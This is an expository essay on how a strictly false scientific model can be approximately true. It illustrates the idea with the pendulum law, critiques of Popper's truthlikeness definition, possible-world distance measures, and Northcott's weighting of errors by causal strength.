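# Approximate truth and idealised models: judging a model that is right about some causes and wrong about others

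## What does it mean to say that a false model is close to the truth?

Nearly every scientific model is false in some detail. Chemists treat gas molecules as if they took up no room, and astronomers treat planets as points. Scientists still often say that one false model is closer to the truth than another. Philosophers of science call a claim or model approximately true when it is strictly false but near the truth in the respects under judgement. They disagree about what this nearness is. The simple pendulum, a weight (the bob) that swings from a light rod or string, shows why.

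Textbooks give the pendulum's period, the time it takes to swing over and back again, as

T = 2π√(L/g)

where L is the length and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.81 metres per second squared. Carvalhaes and Suppes (2008), in *Approximations for the period of the simple pendulum*, find an equivalent result at the end of a treatise that Christiaan Huygens published in 1673. The formula has no place for the amplitude, the widest angle that the bob reaches from the vertical. By this law a bob that starts from 60 degrees takes exactly as long over its swing as a bob that starts from 5. Real pendulums take longer over wide swings.

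The error enters in the derivation, which Lima and Arun set out in *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum*. The bob's angle θ obeys the equation d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0. This has no solution in elementary functions, so textbooks replace sin θ with θ, in radians. At 20 degrees the change hardly matters (0.349 instead of 0.342). At 60 degrees (1.047 instead of 0.866) it exaggerates the pull back towards the bottom by about a fifth. A stronger pull brings the bob back sooner, so the law's period is always too short.

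The exact period is

T = 2π√(L/g) · f(A)

where A is the amplitude and f is a factor that depends on the amplitude and on nothing else. Denker (2025), in *Classical Simple Pendulum*, gives a quick way to work it out. Start with the numbers 1 and cos(A/2). Replace them with their average and the square root of their product, and go on doing so until the two agree; f is 1 divided by the number they settle on. For 20 degrees the starting numbers are 1 and 0.98481, and a single round turns them into 0.99240 and 0.99237, so f is about 1.0077. The true period is about 0.8% longer than the law's. At 60 degrees f is 1.0732, and the true period is about 7.3% longer.

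The law is right about how length affects the period, although it is wrong about amplitude. L does not appear in f, so at any fixed amplitude a pendulum four times as long takes exactly twice as long to swing, as the law implies.

### Close about what?

Whether this model is close to the truth depends on what one wants to know. The law gives the exact ratio between the periods of two pendulums at the same amplitude, but it gets the difference in seconds wrong. At 60 degrees, going from one metre to four adds 2.15 seconds to the period, and the law gives 2.01. So the law is right about the effect of length only when that effect is expressed as a ratio.

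The law is less accurate at predicting where the bob is at a given moment. *Finding the period of a simple pendulum* (2018) follows a pendulum with an amplitude of 45 degrees, for which the law's period is only about 4% out. After about 13 swings, the calculated pendulum is half a period out of step with the real one, so the calculation puts the bob at one end of its arc when it is really at the other.

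How much error is tolerable also depends on the user. Lima and Arun take 0.1% as the typical error of a stopwatch measurement, and the law stays within that only up to about 7 degrees. Other physicists allow 1%, which extends the range to about 23 degrees, and Carvalhaes and Suppes call the choice of range somewhat arbitrary. Clockmakers need far more accuracy, since a very good pendulum clock, according to Denker, keeps time to about one part in ten million. Old astronomical clocks had amplitudes below 1.5 degrees, but even at 1.5 degrees the law is out by about 43 parts in a million, or nearly four seconds a day. At the other extreme, Galileo's pulse was too coarse a clock to show that the period varies with amplitude. *The Not-so-simple Pendulum* (2014) retells the story that he used it to time a swinging chandelier in Pisa and concluded that the period was constant.

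The law also implies that amplitude makes no difference to the period. This is false at every amplitude, even where the numerical error is far too small to notice.

Three terms help to keep these questions apart. The target system is the real thing that a model is about, such as a particular brass bob on a particular string. The target of approximation is the set of facts about the target system against which someone judges the model, such as the ratios of periods or the bob's position after a minute. The explanandum is the fact or effect that scientists want a model to explain. If the explanandum is that a tall clock's pendulum takes longer to swing than a mantel clock's, the textbook law contains the relevant cause, which is the pendulum's length. But the law contains nothing that could explain why the same pendulum takes longer to swing when someone pulls it further back.

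### Omission, idealisation and approximation

A model can depart from the truth by omission, which leaves a factor out without asserting anything false about it, or by idealisation, which is a deliberate false assumption. Chakravartty draws this distinction in *Truth and Representation in Science*, where he calls omission "abstraction". His example of omission is the usual model of the pendulum, which leaves out air resistance. His example of idealisation is Newton's assumption, in deriving the laws of planetary motion, that the sun is at rest. By Newton's own theory, this would require the sun to have infinite mass, which Newton did not believe it had.

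Chakravartty distinguishes abstractions from idealisations by asking whether the model is exactly true of some physically possible system. A pendulum model without air resistance is an abstraction, because a pendulum could swing in a vacuum. Lima and Arun approached that condition by hanging a 0.4-kilogram lead cylinder, heavy and narrow enough that the air would hardly slow it, from 1.5 metres of sewing thread. They timed it with a laser beam, and their measurements lay closer to the exact frictionless period than those of two earlier experiments. The assumption that sin θ equals θ, however, is an idealisation, because it is false of every simple pendulum that moves, whatever its bob or thread.

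On paper, it is harder to tell an omission from a false claim than this suggests, because an equation that leaves drag out looks the same as one in which drag is zero. The difference lies in what the person using the equation means to claim. For example, anyone who uses the textbook law to calculate the period of a 60-degree swing is committed to the false claim that amplitude makes no difference, even though the letter A does not appear in the law and amplitude seems merely to have been left out.

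Approximation is different again. Bakshi (2022), in *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind*, reports a distinction that the philosopher John Norton drew in 2012. For Norton an approximation is an inexact description of the target system, while an idealisation is another system, real or fictitious, some of whose properties describe the target inexactly. His example is a body of unit mass that falls from rest through a thin medium. With a drag coefficient µ its speed after time t is

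v = (g/µ)(1 − e^(−µt)) = gt − gµt²/2 + …

If µ is small, one may drop everything after the first term and write v ≈ gt. This is an approximation, an inexact statement about the body in the medium. One may also imagine a second body falling in a vacuum, for which v = gt holds exactly, and let it stand in for the first. The formula is the same either way. (In what follows, "idealisation" means the false assumption and not the imagined system.)

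The formula's accuracy also depends on how long the body falls, because µt, not just µ, must be small. If µ is 0.1 per second, gt is about 5% too high after one second and 58% too high after ten.

### Truthlikeness, probability, vagueness and success

People often confuse approximate truth with several related concepts. The closest is truthlikeness, or verisimilitude, which is closeness to the whole truth about a matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) explains it with the number of planets, which is eight. The claim that there are nine is false, but much nearer the truth than the claim that there are nine billion. The claims that there are between seven and nine and that there are zero or more are both true, so neither is closer to *being true*, but the first is far more informative and so closer to the whole truth. Truthlikeness depends on both accuracy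 and informativeness, so a precise falsehood can be more truthlike than an uninformative truth. For example, the pendulum law gives a period of 2.006 seconds for a one-metre pendulum swinging to 20 degrees. That is false (the period is about 2.021 seconds), but most people would prefer it to the true statement that the pendulum has some period or other.

Probability measures how strongly the evidence suggests that a claim is true, not how close the claim is to the truth. The claim that the number of planets is zero or more has the highest possible probability, but it gives almost no information about the solar system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Expected Truthlikeness* gives the converse case. We know that there are not seven planets, so the claim that there are seven has probability zero, yet it is more truthlike than some claims we know to be true. Similarly, physicists are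 certain that the pendulum law is false, but it is still close to the truth.

Being close to the truth is different from being true to a degree, as vague claims may be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Why truthlikeness is not probability or vagueness* gives the example of a man, Alan, who is exactly 179 centimetres tall. The claim "Alan is exactly 178 centimetres tall" is precise and clearly false, but very close to the truth. The vague claim "Alan is tall" is a borderline case, and it is less close to the truth.

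Of the related ideas, predictive success is the hardest to keep separate from closeness to the truth. It is the agreement of a model's results with the measurements that people happen to have made. Suppose a laboratory always releases its pendulums from 60 degrees. Its staff could make the textbook law fit their measurements by using 8.52 instead of 9.81 for g. The adjusted law would give the right period for every length they tried, but it would understate the strength of gravity by 13% and still leave out the effect of amplitude. If someone released a pendulum from 5 degrees, the predicted period would be about 7% too long.

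### Interventions and structural causal models

The repaired law fails when someone changes a factor that had always stayed the same. Philosophers and statisticians call such a change an intervention if it sets one variable to a chosen value from outside and leaves the other mechanisms as they are. We can compute the results of interventions from a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others.

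Two lines are enough for an example. A clockmaker builds cases that all leave the bob room for an arc of the same length, s, on each side. Longer pendulums must then swing through smaller angles:

A := s/L

T := 2π√(L/g) · f(A)

The sign := means that the right-hand side determines the left-hand side, and not the other way round. Intervening on a variable means replacing its line with a chosen value. If s is about 26 centimetres, a 25-centimetre pendulum swings to 60 degrees and a one-metre pendulum to 15. If the clockmaker swaps the short pendulum for the long one and both lines stay in force, the period goes from 1.08 to 2.01 seconds, a factor of about 1.87. The period less than doubles because the swing also becomes narrower. If he also intervenes on the amplitude, replacing the first line with A := 60°, the period exactly doubles.

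The textbook law replaces f(A) with 1, so it gives 2 in both cases. That is right for the effect of changing the length while the amplitude stays fixed, but wrong for what happens when someone in this workshop changes the length and lets the amplitude change with it. Both are effects of length, so anyone judging the model has to say which one they mean.

Interventions also let us define the size of a cause's effect. Causal strength is the difference a cause makes to an effect compared with a stated alternative value of the cause, called the contrast, while the background stays fixed. For a one-metre pendulum, an amplitude of 60 degrees adds 0.13 seconds to the period compared with a contrast of 20 degrees, and 0.15 seconds compared with a contrast of 1 degree. According to the textbook law, it adds nothing, whatever the contrast.

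### Why realists need approximate truth

Scientific realists take predictive success as evidence of truth, despite cases like the repaired pendulum law. They think we have reason to believe a good chemistry textbook's claims about atoms and molecules, which nobody can see unaided, as well as its claims about the colours of flames. According to Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, their most influential argument is Hilary Putnam's argument that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not true.

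Realists themselves admit that most theories, past and present, are strictly false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people believe that inquiry aims at truth, that it has made progress towards that aim, and that its theories are nevertheless false or very likely false. Anyone who accepts all three beliefs must allow that some false theories are nearer the truth than others. Karl Popper wanted to be able to make such judgements in good conscience. *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness* (Johansson 2016) quotes his example, the conjecture that Einstein's theory of gravity is untrue but a better approximation to the truth than Newton's.

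Opponents of realism reply by listing past theories that predicted well but that, they think, could not count as even approximately true. I don't see how either side could win this argument without some account of what approximate truth is.

 Much therefore hangs on the definition.

Stathis Psillos offers a definition of approximate truth, which Chakravartty quotes as a summary of the common intuition. A description is approximately true of a state S if there is another state S′ of which it is exactly true, and if specific "conditions of approximation" link S and S′. For the textbook pendulum law, S is a real pendulum and S′ is an imaginary one whose restoring pull grows in exact proportion to the angle. The definition fits this case, but it does not specify how alike the two must be, or in what respects.

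Chakravartty explains approximate truth differently for omissions and idealisations. A model with omissions is more approximately true the more of the relevant factors it includes. An idealised model is more approximately true the less it distorts the factors it does include, and scientists have to work out the degree of distortion case by case. The van der Waals equation, for instance, allows for the size of gas molecules and the attraction between them, and at high pressures it gives more accurate values than the ideal gas law.

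His rule for idealisations suits the pendulum well enough, since f(A) measures the error in the law's period at each amplitude. His rule for omissions is harder to accept as it stands. A count of factors gives the same result for a pendulum model that includes air resistance but not amplitude as for one that includes amplitude but not air resistance, even if one factor affects the period much more than the other.

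## Can closeness be measured by counting true and false claims?

Popper's own definition of closeness to the truth, published in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), also relies on a tally, but of a theory's consequences rather than the causes in a model. The whole truth about a subject, in a given language, is the set of all true sentences about it that the language can express. Popper treats a theory as a set of sentences that includes everything that follows from them. The true sentences in the set are the theory's truth content, and the false ones are its falsity content.

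Theory A is then closer to the truth than theory B if A entails every truth that B entails and no falsehood that B doesn't. A must also entail some truth that B doesn't or avoid some falsehood that B entails.

This gives sensible results for true theories. They have no false consequences, so the one that entails more is closer to the truth. For example, "it is hot and rainy" is closer than "it is hot" if both are true. The whole truth ranks first, and logical truths, such as "it is hot or it isn't", rank last because they are true whatever the weather. But Popper most needed to compare false theories.

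### Why Popper's definition fails

In 1974 the philosophers Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, on this definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than any other. Carl Hempel had proved a slightly more restricted version in 1970 but never published it (Oddie 1986, *Popper on Truthlikeness*).

In Tichý's examples, the weather has only three features: it is hot or cold, rainy or dry, and windy or still. Suppose today is hot, rainy and windy. One forecaster predicted that it would be cold, rainy and windy, and another that it would be cold, dry and still. The first made one mistake and the second made three, so the first forecast should be closer to the truth.

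The first forecast entails the truth that it is rainy, which the second doesn't. But it also entails the falsehood that it is cold *and* rainy, which the second doesn't. The second forecast also entails a truth that the first doesn't, "if it is cold, it is dry". This conditional is true because today isn't cold, and logicians count such a conditional as false only when its first part is true and its second part is false.

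Oddie and Cevolani (2022) show in *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* that the same two tricks work for any pair of false theories. For a false theory A to be closer to the truth than another false theory B, either A must entail a truth that B doesn't, or B must entail a falsehood that A doesn't.

A entails the extra truth, a, and B does not. Since A is false, it also entails some falsehood f. So A entails "a and f", which is false. B can't entail "a and f", because then it would entail a. So A entails a falsehood that B doesn't, which the definition rules out.

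Suppose instead that B entails a falsehood g that A doesn't. Let f be a falsehood that A entails. The conditional "if f, then g" is true, because f is false. B entails the conditional, because B entails g. A can't entail it, because A entails f, so A would then entail g as well, and it doesn't. So B entails a truth that A doesn't, which the definition also rules out.

Counting the consequences instead of checking whether one set contains the other doesn't help. The three features allow eight states of the weather, and so 256 logically distinct propositions, one for each set of states. A forecast that picks out a single wrong state entails 128 of these propositions, of which 64 are true and 64 false, whichever wrong state it picks.

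Popper was tempted to ignore falsity content and compare only truth contents. This ranks false theories, but whenever one false theory entails another, it counts the stronger one as closer to the truth. Anyone could then bring the false claim that there are nine planets closer to the truth by adding that they are all made of green cheese, which philosophers call the child's play objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this problem to the assumption that closeness depends only on whether a claim is true and how much it asserts. That assumption wrongly implies that the claims of nine planets and of nine billion are equally close, since both are false and roughly equally strong.

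### Counting only relevant consequences

Both tricks in the proof use consequences that nobody would list when describing a forecast. "Cold and rainy" joins two claims that the forecast makes separately, and "if it is cold, it is dry" is a weaker version of "it is dry". Gerhard Schurz and Paul Weingartner therefore keep Popper's comparison but restrict it to relevant consequences. In the weather example, these are simple claims such as "it is rainy", their negations, and "or" statements that combine them without unnecessary parts.

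The first forecast then has three relevant consequences (cold, rainy, windy), two of them true. The second also has three (cold, dry, still), all false. The first is closer to the truth because it has more true consequences and the second shares its only false one. The same method ranks "hot and dry" above "dry", and "dry" above "cold and dry". None of these comparisons was possible on Popper's definition.

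In this form, the method still never ranks a false claim above a true one, even when the true claim is as empty as "it is hot or it isn't". Schurz and Weingartner addressed this problem in 2010 by giving each relevant consequence a numerical weight and adding up the weights. This assumes that the number of relevant consequences is finite.

A simpler rule would count only the basic claims about heat, rain and wind. But "hot or rainy" entails none of these, and neither does "cold or dry", so the rule would treat both as containing no information. Cevolani and Festa (2020), in *A partial consequence account of truthlikeness*, solve this with partial entailment. There are four combinations of heat and rain, and "hot or rainy" rules out one. Two of the remaining three are hot, so the claim supports "hot" to a degree of two thirds, compared with a half when we know nothing. It can therefore get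 credit for a truth that it supports but doesn't entail. This keeps what they think Popper got right, that truthlikeness is "a mixture of truth and information", a phrase they take from Oddie.

### Measuring the distance between possible worlds

Tichý and Risto Hilpinen started from likeness between possible worlds rather than from counting consequences. A possible world is a complete way that things might be, and Tichý's weather example has eight of them. A natural measure of a world's distance from the actual one is the number of features on which the two differ. Mathematicians call this the city-block distance, because it resembles the number of blocks a pedestrian must walk on a street grid.

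If the actual world is hot, rainy and windy, its distance from itself is 0. Three worlds are at distance 1: hot, rainy and still; hot, dry and windy; and cold, rainy and windy. Another three are at distance 2: hot, dry and still; cold, rainy and still; and cold, dry and windy. The cold, dry and still world is at distance 3. (Miller objected that these distances change if one describes the same weather in other predicates.)

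Most propositions are true in more than one world, so their several distances have to be combined into one. Hilpinen used the nearest and the furthest world. The distance to the nearest measures how close the proposition is to being true, and the distance to the furthest gives an idea of how much it leaves open. For him, one proposition is closer to the truth than another if neither distance is greater and at least one is smaller. Every true proposition has a nearest world at distance 0, so on his rule no false proposition can be closer to the truth than a true one. Ilkka Niiniluoto removed this restriction in 1977 by averaging the two distances (the min-max average). Tichý and Oddie prefer the plain average over all the worlds in which the proposition is true.

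| Proposition | True? | Distances of its worlds | Min-max average | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy and windy | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hot and rainy | yes | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hot, rainy and still | no | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Hot | yes | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Hot or rainy | yes | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1.0 | 1.17 |
| Hot and dry | no | 1, 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Hot or not hot | yes | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
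| Not hot | no | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Cold and dry | no | 2, 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Cold, dry and still | no | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints plain averages of 1.3 for "hot" and 1.7 for "not hot". These must be slips, since the four distances add up to 4 for "hot" and 8 for "not hot", which makes the averages 1 and 2. The correction matters a little because the Encyclopedia uses "hot, rainy and still" as its example of a falsehood that is closer to the truth than a true claim, "hot". On the corrected average, the two are equally close. The falsehood is still closer than "hot or rainy" on the plain average, and closer than "hot or not hot" on both averages.

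The Encyclopedia also suggests that its examples may be enough to show that the plain average is better than the min-max average, but with the corrected figures the two averages agree on every example. They disagree about "hot or rainy", which contains less information than "hot". The min-max average ranks the two propositions equally because they have the same minimum and maximum distances from the truth. The plain average ranks "hot" higher.

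One can also work out the plain average feature by feature. "Hot" is wrong about heat in none of its four worlds, about rain in half of them and about wind in half, so its average is 0 + ½ + ½ = 1. For "hot or rainy" the shares are a third, a third and a half, which add up to about 1.17. Partial entailment relies on the same proportions, so it is unsurprising that, according to the Encyclopedia, Cevolani and Festa's account turns out almost identical to one version of the likeness approach, even though it started from Popper's consequences.

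### When a stronger truth comes out further away

If closeness is measured by the plain average, a weaker truth can count as closer to the whole truth than a stronger one that entails it, a consequence Popper would have rejected. "Hot or dry" is true today, because it is hot. It is true in six worlds, whose distances add up to 9, so its average is 1.5. The weaker claim "hot, dry or windy" is true in those six worlds and one more, the cold, rainy and windy one, which is only at distance 1. Its average is therefore lower, at 10/7, or about 1.43.

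The Encyclopedia argues that we should perhaps accept such results. The claim that the number of planets is between 10 and 20 is false, because there are 8. Raising the lower limit step by step until only 20 is left makes the claim stronger but seems to move it further from the truth. Adding "8, or" to the front of each claim in the series makes every claim true. The Encyclopedia argues that it would be strange if this small change turned a steady decline into a steady improvement, so a stronger truth can be further from the whole truth than a weaker one.

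This may be a good argument against Popper's principle, but it only partly supports averaging. The average distance rises at first, from 6.4 for "8, or between 10 and 20" to 8.4 for "8, or between 17 and 20", but then falls to 6 for "8 or 20", which is lower than at the start. Anyone who thinks the true claims get steadily worse must therefore reject the plain average as well.

Niiniluoto's later measure combines the minimum distance with the sum of all the distances. Ruling out a false possibility always makes the sum smaller, so a stronger truth always comes out closer than a weaker one. The Encyclopedia reports that a simple version, the average of the two numbers, puts "cold, dry and still" (3) closer to the truth than "cold and dry" (3.5). That looks wrong, since the longer claim only adds another mistake. But the result depends on the scale. Niiniluoto (2021), in *Approaching probabilistic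 laws*, says his measure uses a normalised sum. If we divide the minimum by 3 and the sum by 12, the largest values they can have here, the averages become 0.63 and 0.54, and "cold and dry" comes out closer, as expected, though a heavy enough weight on the sum would reverse the order again.

Schurz and Weingartner regard this freedom as the main weakness of the likeness approach. Even if everyone agrees on the distances between worlds, there are many ways to use them to calculate a proposition's distance from the truth, and apparently no objective way to choose among them. Tichý would let intuitions about particular cases decide. Popper and Miller put more trust in general principles, above all the principle that the stronger of two true propositions is closer to the truth. Niiniluoto adjusts intuitions and principles in light of each other. These disputes have little effect on the comparison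 between the two forecasters, because they mostly concern claims that leave several possibilities open, and each forecast picks out a single world.

### Distances between laws

Many scientific claims relate quantities to one another, as the pendulum law does. To compare such a law f with the true law g, Niiniluoto takes the gap between their values at every point and combines the gaps into one number, using a family of measures called Minkowski metrics:

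Δₚ(f, g) = (∫ |f(x) − g(x)|ᵖ dx)^(1/p)

With p = 1, all the gaps add up. With p = 2, large gaps count for more, and as p goes to infinity, only the largest gap matters.

The choice of p can reverse a ranking. Suppose someone wants a single figure for the period of a one-metre pendulum at all amplitudes from 0 to 60 degrees. The true period rises from 2.006 to 2.153 seconds over this range. A figure of 2.041 seconds is wrong by 0.036 seconds on average and by 0.112 at worst. A figure of 2.080 is wrong by 0.045 on average but by only 0.074 at worst. The first figure is closer to the truth if p is 1, and the second is closer if p is infinite.

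Vassend (2018), in *A Verisimilitude Framework for Inductive Inference, With an Application to Phylogenetics*, argues that our interests should settle the choice. He imagines researchers who use a straight line to predict the wind speed of tropical storms from their air pressure, although they know the true relationship is not linear. If the aim is to construct a building that can withstand storms, the largest error matters more than the average one. But the standard statistical method picks the line that makes the data most probable. If the measurements scatter normally around the line, this method tends towards the line with the smallest average squared error, so more data would lead the researchers to the line they need only by coincidence.

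Minkowski metrics also leave out the shape of a law, as Niiniluoto acknowledges. Suppose one pendulum law always makes the period 0.05 seconds too long, while another gives values that wobble around the true ones and are never more than 0.01 seconds out. Every Minkowski metric puts the wobbly law closer to the truth. Yet the first law gives exactly the right change in period for any change in amplitude, while the second may imply that the period gets shorter when it really gets longer. The dissertation *Truthlikeness for deterministic and probabilistic laws* presents other counterexamples to the Minkowski definition. García Lapeña's proposal, which Niiniluoto cites, combines accuracy with a second factor, "nomicity", which is meant to account for shape.

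Some laws state probabilities. For these Niiniluoto recommends the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the true probabilities pᵢ of the possible outcomes with the probabilities qᵢ that a hypothesis assigns to them:

div(p, q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The formula fails when a hypothesis gives zero probability to something that can happen. Suppose that 95% of swans are white. The hypothesis that all swans are white gives black swans a probability of zero, so the formula divides by zero. Yet this hypothesis is surely closer to the truth than the hypothesis that half of them are white. Niiniluoto uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence for such cases, which compares each set of probabilities with the average of the two and so avoids dividing by zero. It puts "all white" about 0.03 from the truth and "half white" about 0.21, on a scale from 0 to 1.

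Neither divergence depends on how similar the outcomes are. Suppose that no rain, light rain and heavy rain each have a true probability of one third. One forecaster gives them 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, and another gives them 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. Both divergences give these forecasts the same score, because they contain the same three numbers in a different order. Niiniluoto suggests measuring instead how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn the forecast into the true distribution. If neighbouring outcomes are half a unit apart, the first forecast is at a distance of 1/6 and the second at 1/4, because the second puts its excess probability on heavy rain, at one end of the range. He offers this as an idea for further research.

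Cevolani and Festa (2021) propose a single measure for both probabilistic and ordinary truths. Vignero and Wenmackers (2021), in *Degrees of riskiness, falsifiability, and truthlikeness*, offer a tentative measure for probabilistic theories and use a stock market example to show why one is needed. One pundit predicts that an index will end up within a narrow range, and another predicts a range ten times as wide. The result lands just outside the narrow range. If these are the only two hypotheses, the evidence reduces the probability of the first to zero and raises that of the second to one. Yet the first pundit's prediction was quite specific and very nearly right, and the true distribution may resemble his more than his rival's.

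### Mistakes that count the same

The city-block distance adds one for every mistake, whatever the mistake is about. The simplest measure for claims about which kinds of thing exist, which Niiniluoto discusses, likewise gives every mistaken claim the same weight. He also describes alternatives that take resemblance into account. On one of them, "all ravens are grey" is closer to the truth than "all ravens are white", because grey is more like black. But the resemblance between two colours doesn't measure how much a cause contributes to an effect.

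Suppose a street floods on our hot, rainy and windy day, and someone wants to know why. "Hot, dry and windy" and "hot, rainy and still" each contain one mistake, so each is at distance 1 from the truth. But the first is wrong about the rain, which caused the flood, while the second is wrong only about the wind, which had almost nothing to do with it.

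## How can errors be weighted by the causes they concern?

The mistake about the rain seems worse than the mistake about the wind, although logically they are alike. In *Approximate truth and causal strength in science*, Northcott (2004) argues that earlier accounts of approximate truth fail partly because they cannot allow for logically equal errors that matter to very different degrees. He therefore weights each error by the strength of the cause it concerns, so that errors about causes that made more difference count for more.

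Suppose the water in the street is 20 centimetres deep. Without the rain there would have been no water at all. Without the wind, which blew some leaves into a drain, there would have been 19 centimetres. The rain made a difference of 20 centimetres and the wind a difference of 1, so it is a far worse mistake to leave out the rain. (Barnes had earlier used a notion of "approximate causal explanation" to defend scientific progress against Miller's objection that truthlikeness depends on one's language.)

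These weights apply only to the flood. If someone asks why a tree fell across the same street, the wind may matter most. Northcott concludes that a particular model can get nearer the truth about a particular explanandum, but that it makes no sense to say that science in general is getting nearer the truth. He reaches this conclusion in discussing models with incommensurable ontologies, which divide the world into such different things that they are hard to compare claim by claim. If he is right, Popper's conjecture that Einstein's theory is closer to the truth than Newton's is incomplete until someone specifies the explanandum, such as the orbit of Mercury.

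He also distinguishes an "ontological" from an "empirical" sense of approximate truth, a distinction he considers crucial and underappreciated. The names suggest that the first means being right about the causes at work and the second means being right about the results. A model can be right about one but not the other, as the third model in the example below shows.

### How much difference a cause makes

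In later work, Northcott (2012), in *Partial Explanations in Social Science*, defines the strength of a cause X for an effect Y as

y(actual) − y(contrast)

The first term is the value Y takes when X has its actual value, and the second is the value Y would have had if X had taken its contrast value and the background had stayed the same.

His example is kicking a ball. The strength of the kick is the ball's acceleration with the kick minus its acceleration without it. The background has to stay fixed, because if a gust of wind starts just as the player kicks, a comparison with the still air beforehand measures the kick and the gust together. Strength is measured in the units of the effect. It is zero if the cause makes no difference and negative if the cause works against the effect. If less water would have evaporated on a cold day, leaving the street 21 centimetres deep, the heat has a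 strength of −1 centimetre.

Northcott lets the background change as long as changing X causes the change. In the clockmaker's workshop, the causal strength of the pendulum's length therefore includes the effect of the narrower swing that the change in length produces.

The definition also applies when the effect either happens or doesn't, if we let Y be its probability. If we care about ratios rather than differences, as with the pendulum law, we can apply the same subtraction to the logarithm of Y.

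A cause's strength is also different from its amount. At Waterloo there were, let us say, ten times as many British soldiers as Prussian ones. Neither army could have beaten Napoleon alone, so each has a causal strength of 1 for the victory. A model of the battle that leaves out the Prussians is therefore as wrong about why Napoleon lost as one that leaves out the British. The British would be the stronger cause of the number of French soldiers killed.

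### Three models of one effect

A small example, which doesn't use Northcott's own formula, shows how such weights affect a comparison of models. Three causes, A, B and C, have strengths of 8, 3 and 1, each compared with its absence. They don't interact, and there would be no effect without them, so their strengths add up to the whole effect, 12. For each model, we add up the absolute differences between the strengths it gives the causes and their true strengths.

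| | A | B | C | Total effect | Wrong strengths | Summed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 8 | 3 | 1 | 12 | | |
| Model 1 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Model 3 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 12 | 2 | 8 |

Models 1 and 2 each omit one cause, so they make the same number of mistakes. But their summed errors are 1 and 8, because Model 1 omits the weakest cause and Model 2 omits the strongest. Model 3 includes all three causes and predicts the total exactly, but only because it makes A too weak by 4 and B too strong by 4. Anyone who wanted only the total would choose Model 3. But if they then removed A, they would expect the total to fall by 4, and it would fall by 8.

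The table treats an omitted cause as having zero strength. As with amplitude in the pendulum law, this is fair if someone uses Model 2 to calculate the whole effect. But if someone offers the model only as an account of what B and C contribute, it contains no error.

Adding up the gaps is also only one way to combine them. If we square them first, the totals are 1, 64 and 32, and Model 3 comes out well ahead of Model 2. This is again a choice between Minkowski metrics, and causal strengths don't determine which one to use, so we shouldn't put much weight on the tie between Models 2 and 3. Model 1 comes first on every Minkowski metric.

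### What the cause is compared with

A fire investigator blames a gas leak and not the oxygen in the room, although the fire needed both. Northcott explains this by the choice of contrast. We compare the room with normal rooms, which have oxygen but no leak, so only the leak makes a difference. If we compared it with a room without oxygen, the oxygen would be a strong cause too.

The same change can alter how Models 1 and 2 compare. Suppose that A never drops to zero in practice, and that its usual level contributes 7 of its 8 units. If we want to know why the effect is higher today than usual, the natural contrast for A is its usual level, and its strength falls from 8 to 1. Model 2, which omits A, is now wrong about A by only 1, and Model 1 is still wrong about C by 1, so the two models tie even though neither the models nor the facts have changed.

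Northcott (2008), in *Weighted Explanations in History*, concedes that our interests determine which causes and effects we discuss and which contrast we use. A historian who asks how many deaths the sanctions against Iraq caused might compare them with milder sanctions, no sanctions, development aid or military action. Northcott argues that once we have made these choices, the strength of the cause is as objective as a compass bearing or a relative velocity, each of which also depends on a point of reference. This offers a reply to the objection that weighting errors by causes makes approximate truth a matter of taste.

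I find this reply convincing up to a point, but it implies that two people can disagree about which of two models is closer to the truth and both be right, because each has a different contrast in mind. A claim of closeness without stated contrasts may be too indefinite to be true or false.

An explanation needs a contrast for the effect as well. Northcott asks why the first atomic bombing happened when it did, and considers two causes, the fine weather on the day and Japan's reluctance to surrender. If either had been absent, there would probably have been no bombing on 6 August 1945, so both have high causal strength. But bad weather would have delayed the bombing by a few days, while if Japan had been willing to surrender, the bombing might have been delayed for years or never happened.

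He therefore adds a measure of explanatory strength for effects that either happen or don't. It is the probability of the actual outcome given the actual cause, plus the probability of the contrast outcome given the contrast cause. A perfect explanation scores 2, and an irrelevant one often scores 1. If the contrast outcome is a bombing in the few days after 6 August, his invented figures give the weather a score of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and the Japanese attitude 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. If the contrast outcome is a first bombing in some later year, the order reverses, and leaving the weather out of a model of the bombing would matter little.

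### When causes depend on each other

In the three-model example, each cause adds the same amount whatever the others do. Gravity and electricity act on a particle in this way, and it is easy to say how much of the acceleration is due to each. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, contrasts these forces with genes and environment, neither of which produces any exam results without the other. He reports that biologists agree it is meaningless to ask how much of one person's result is due to each. He thinks the same definition covers both cases.

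Take an effect that depends on two causes like this:

Y = 2a + 2b + 4ab

The last term is an interaction, so each cause has a larger effect when the other is present. If a and b are both 1, the effect is 8. Without a, only 2b is left, so the effect is 2 and the strength of a is 8 − 2 = 6. The strength of b is also 6, by the same reasoning, so the strengths add up to 12 although the whole effect is 8.

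The definition doesn't require the strengths to add up to the effect, because each one measures how much the effect would change if that cause alone went back to zero. Northcott makes the same point with invented earnings figures, in which a white college graduate earns 7 units. The same person without college would earn 3, and so would a Black graduate. College and race therefore each have a strength of 4, and together these make 8, more than the 7 units earned. He thinks it is wrong to picture the causes as sharing a fixed amount of credit.

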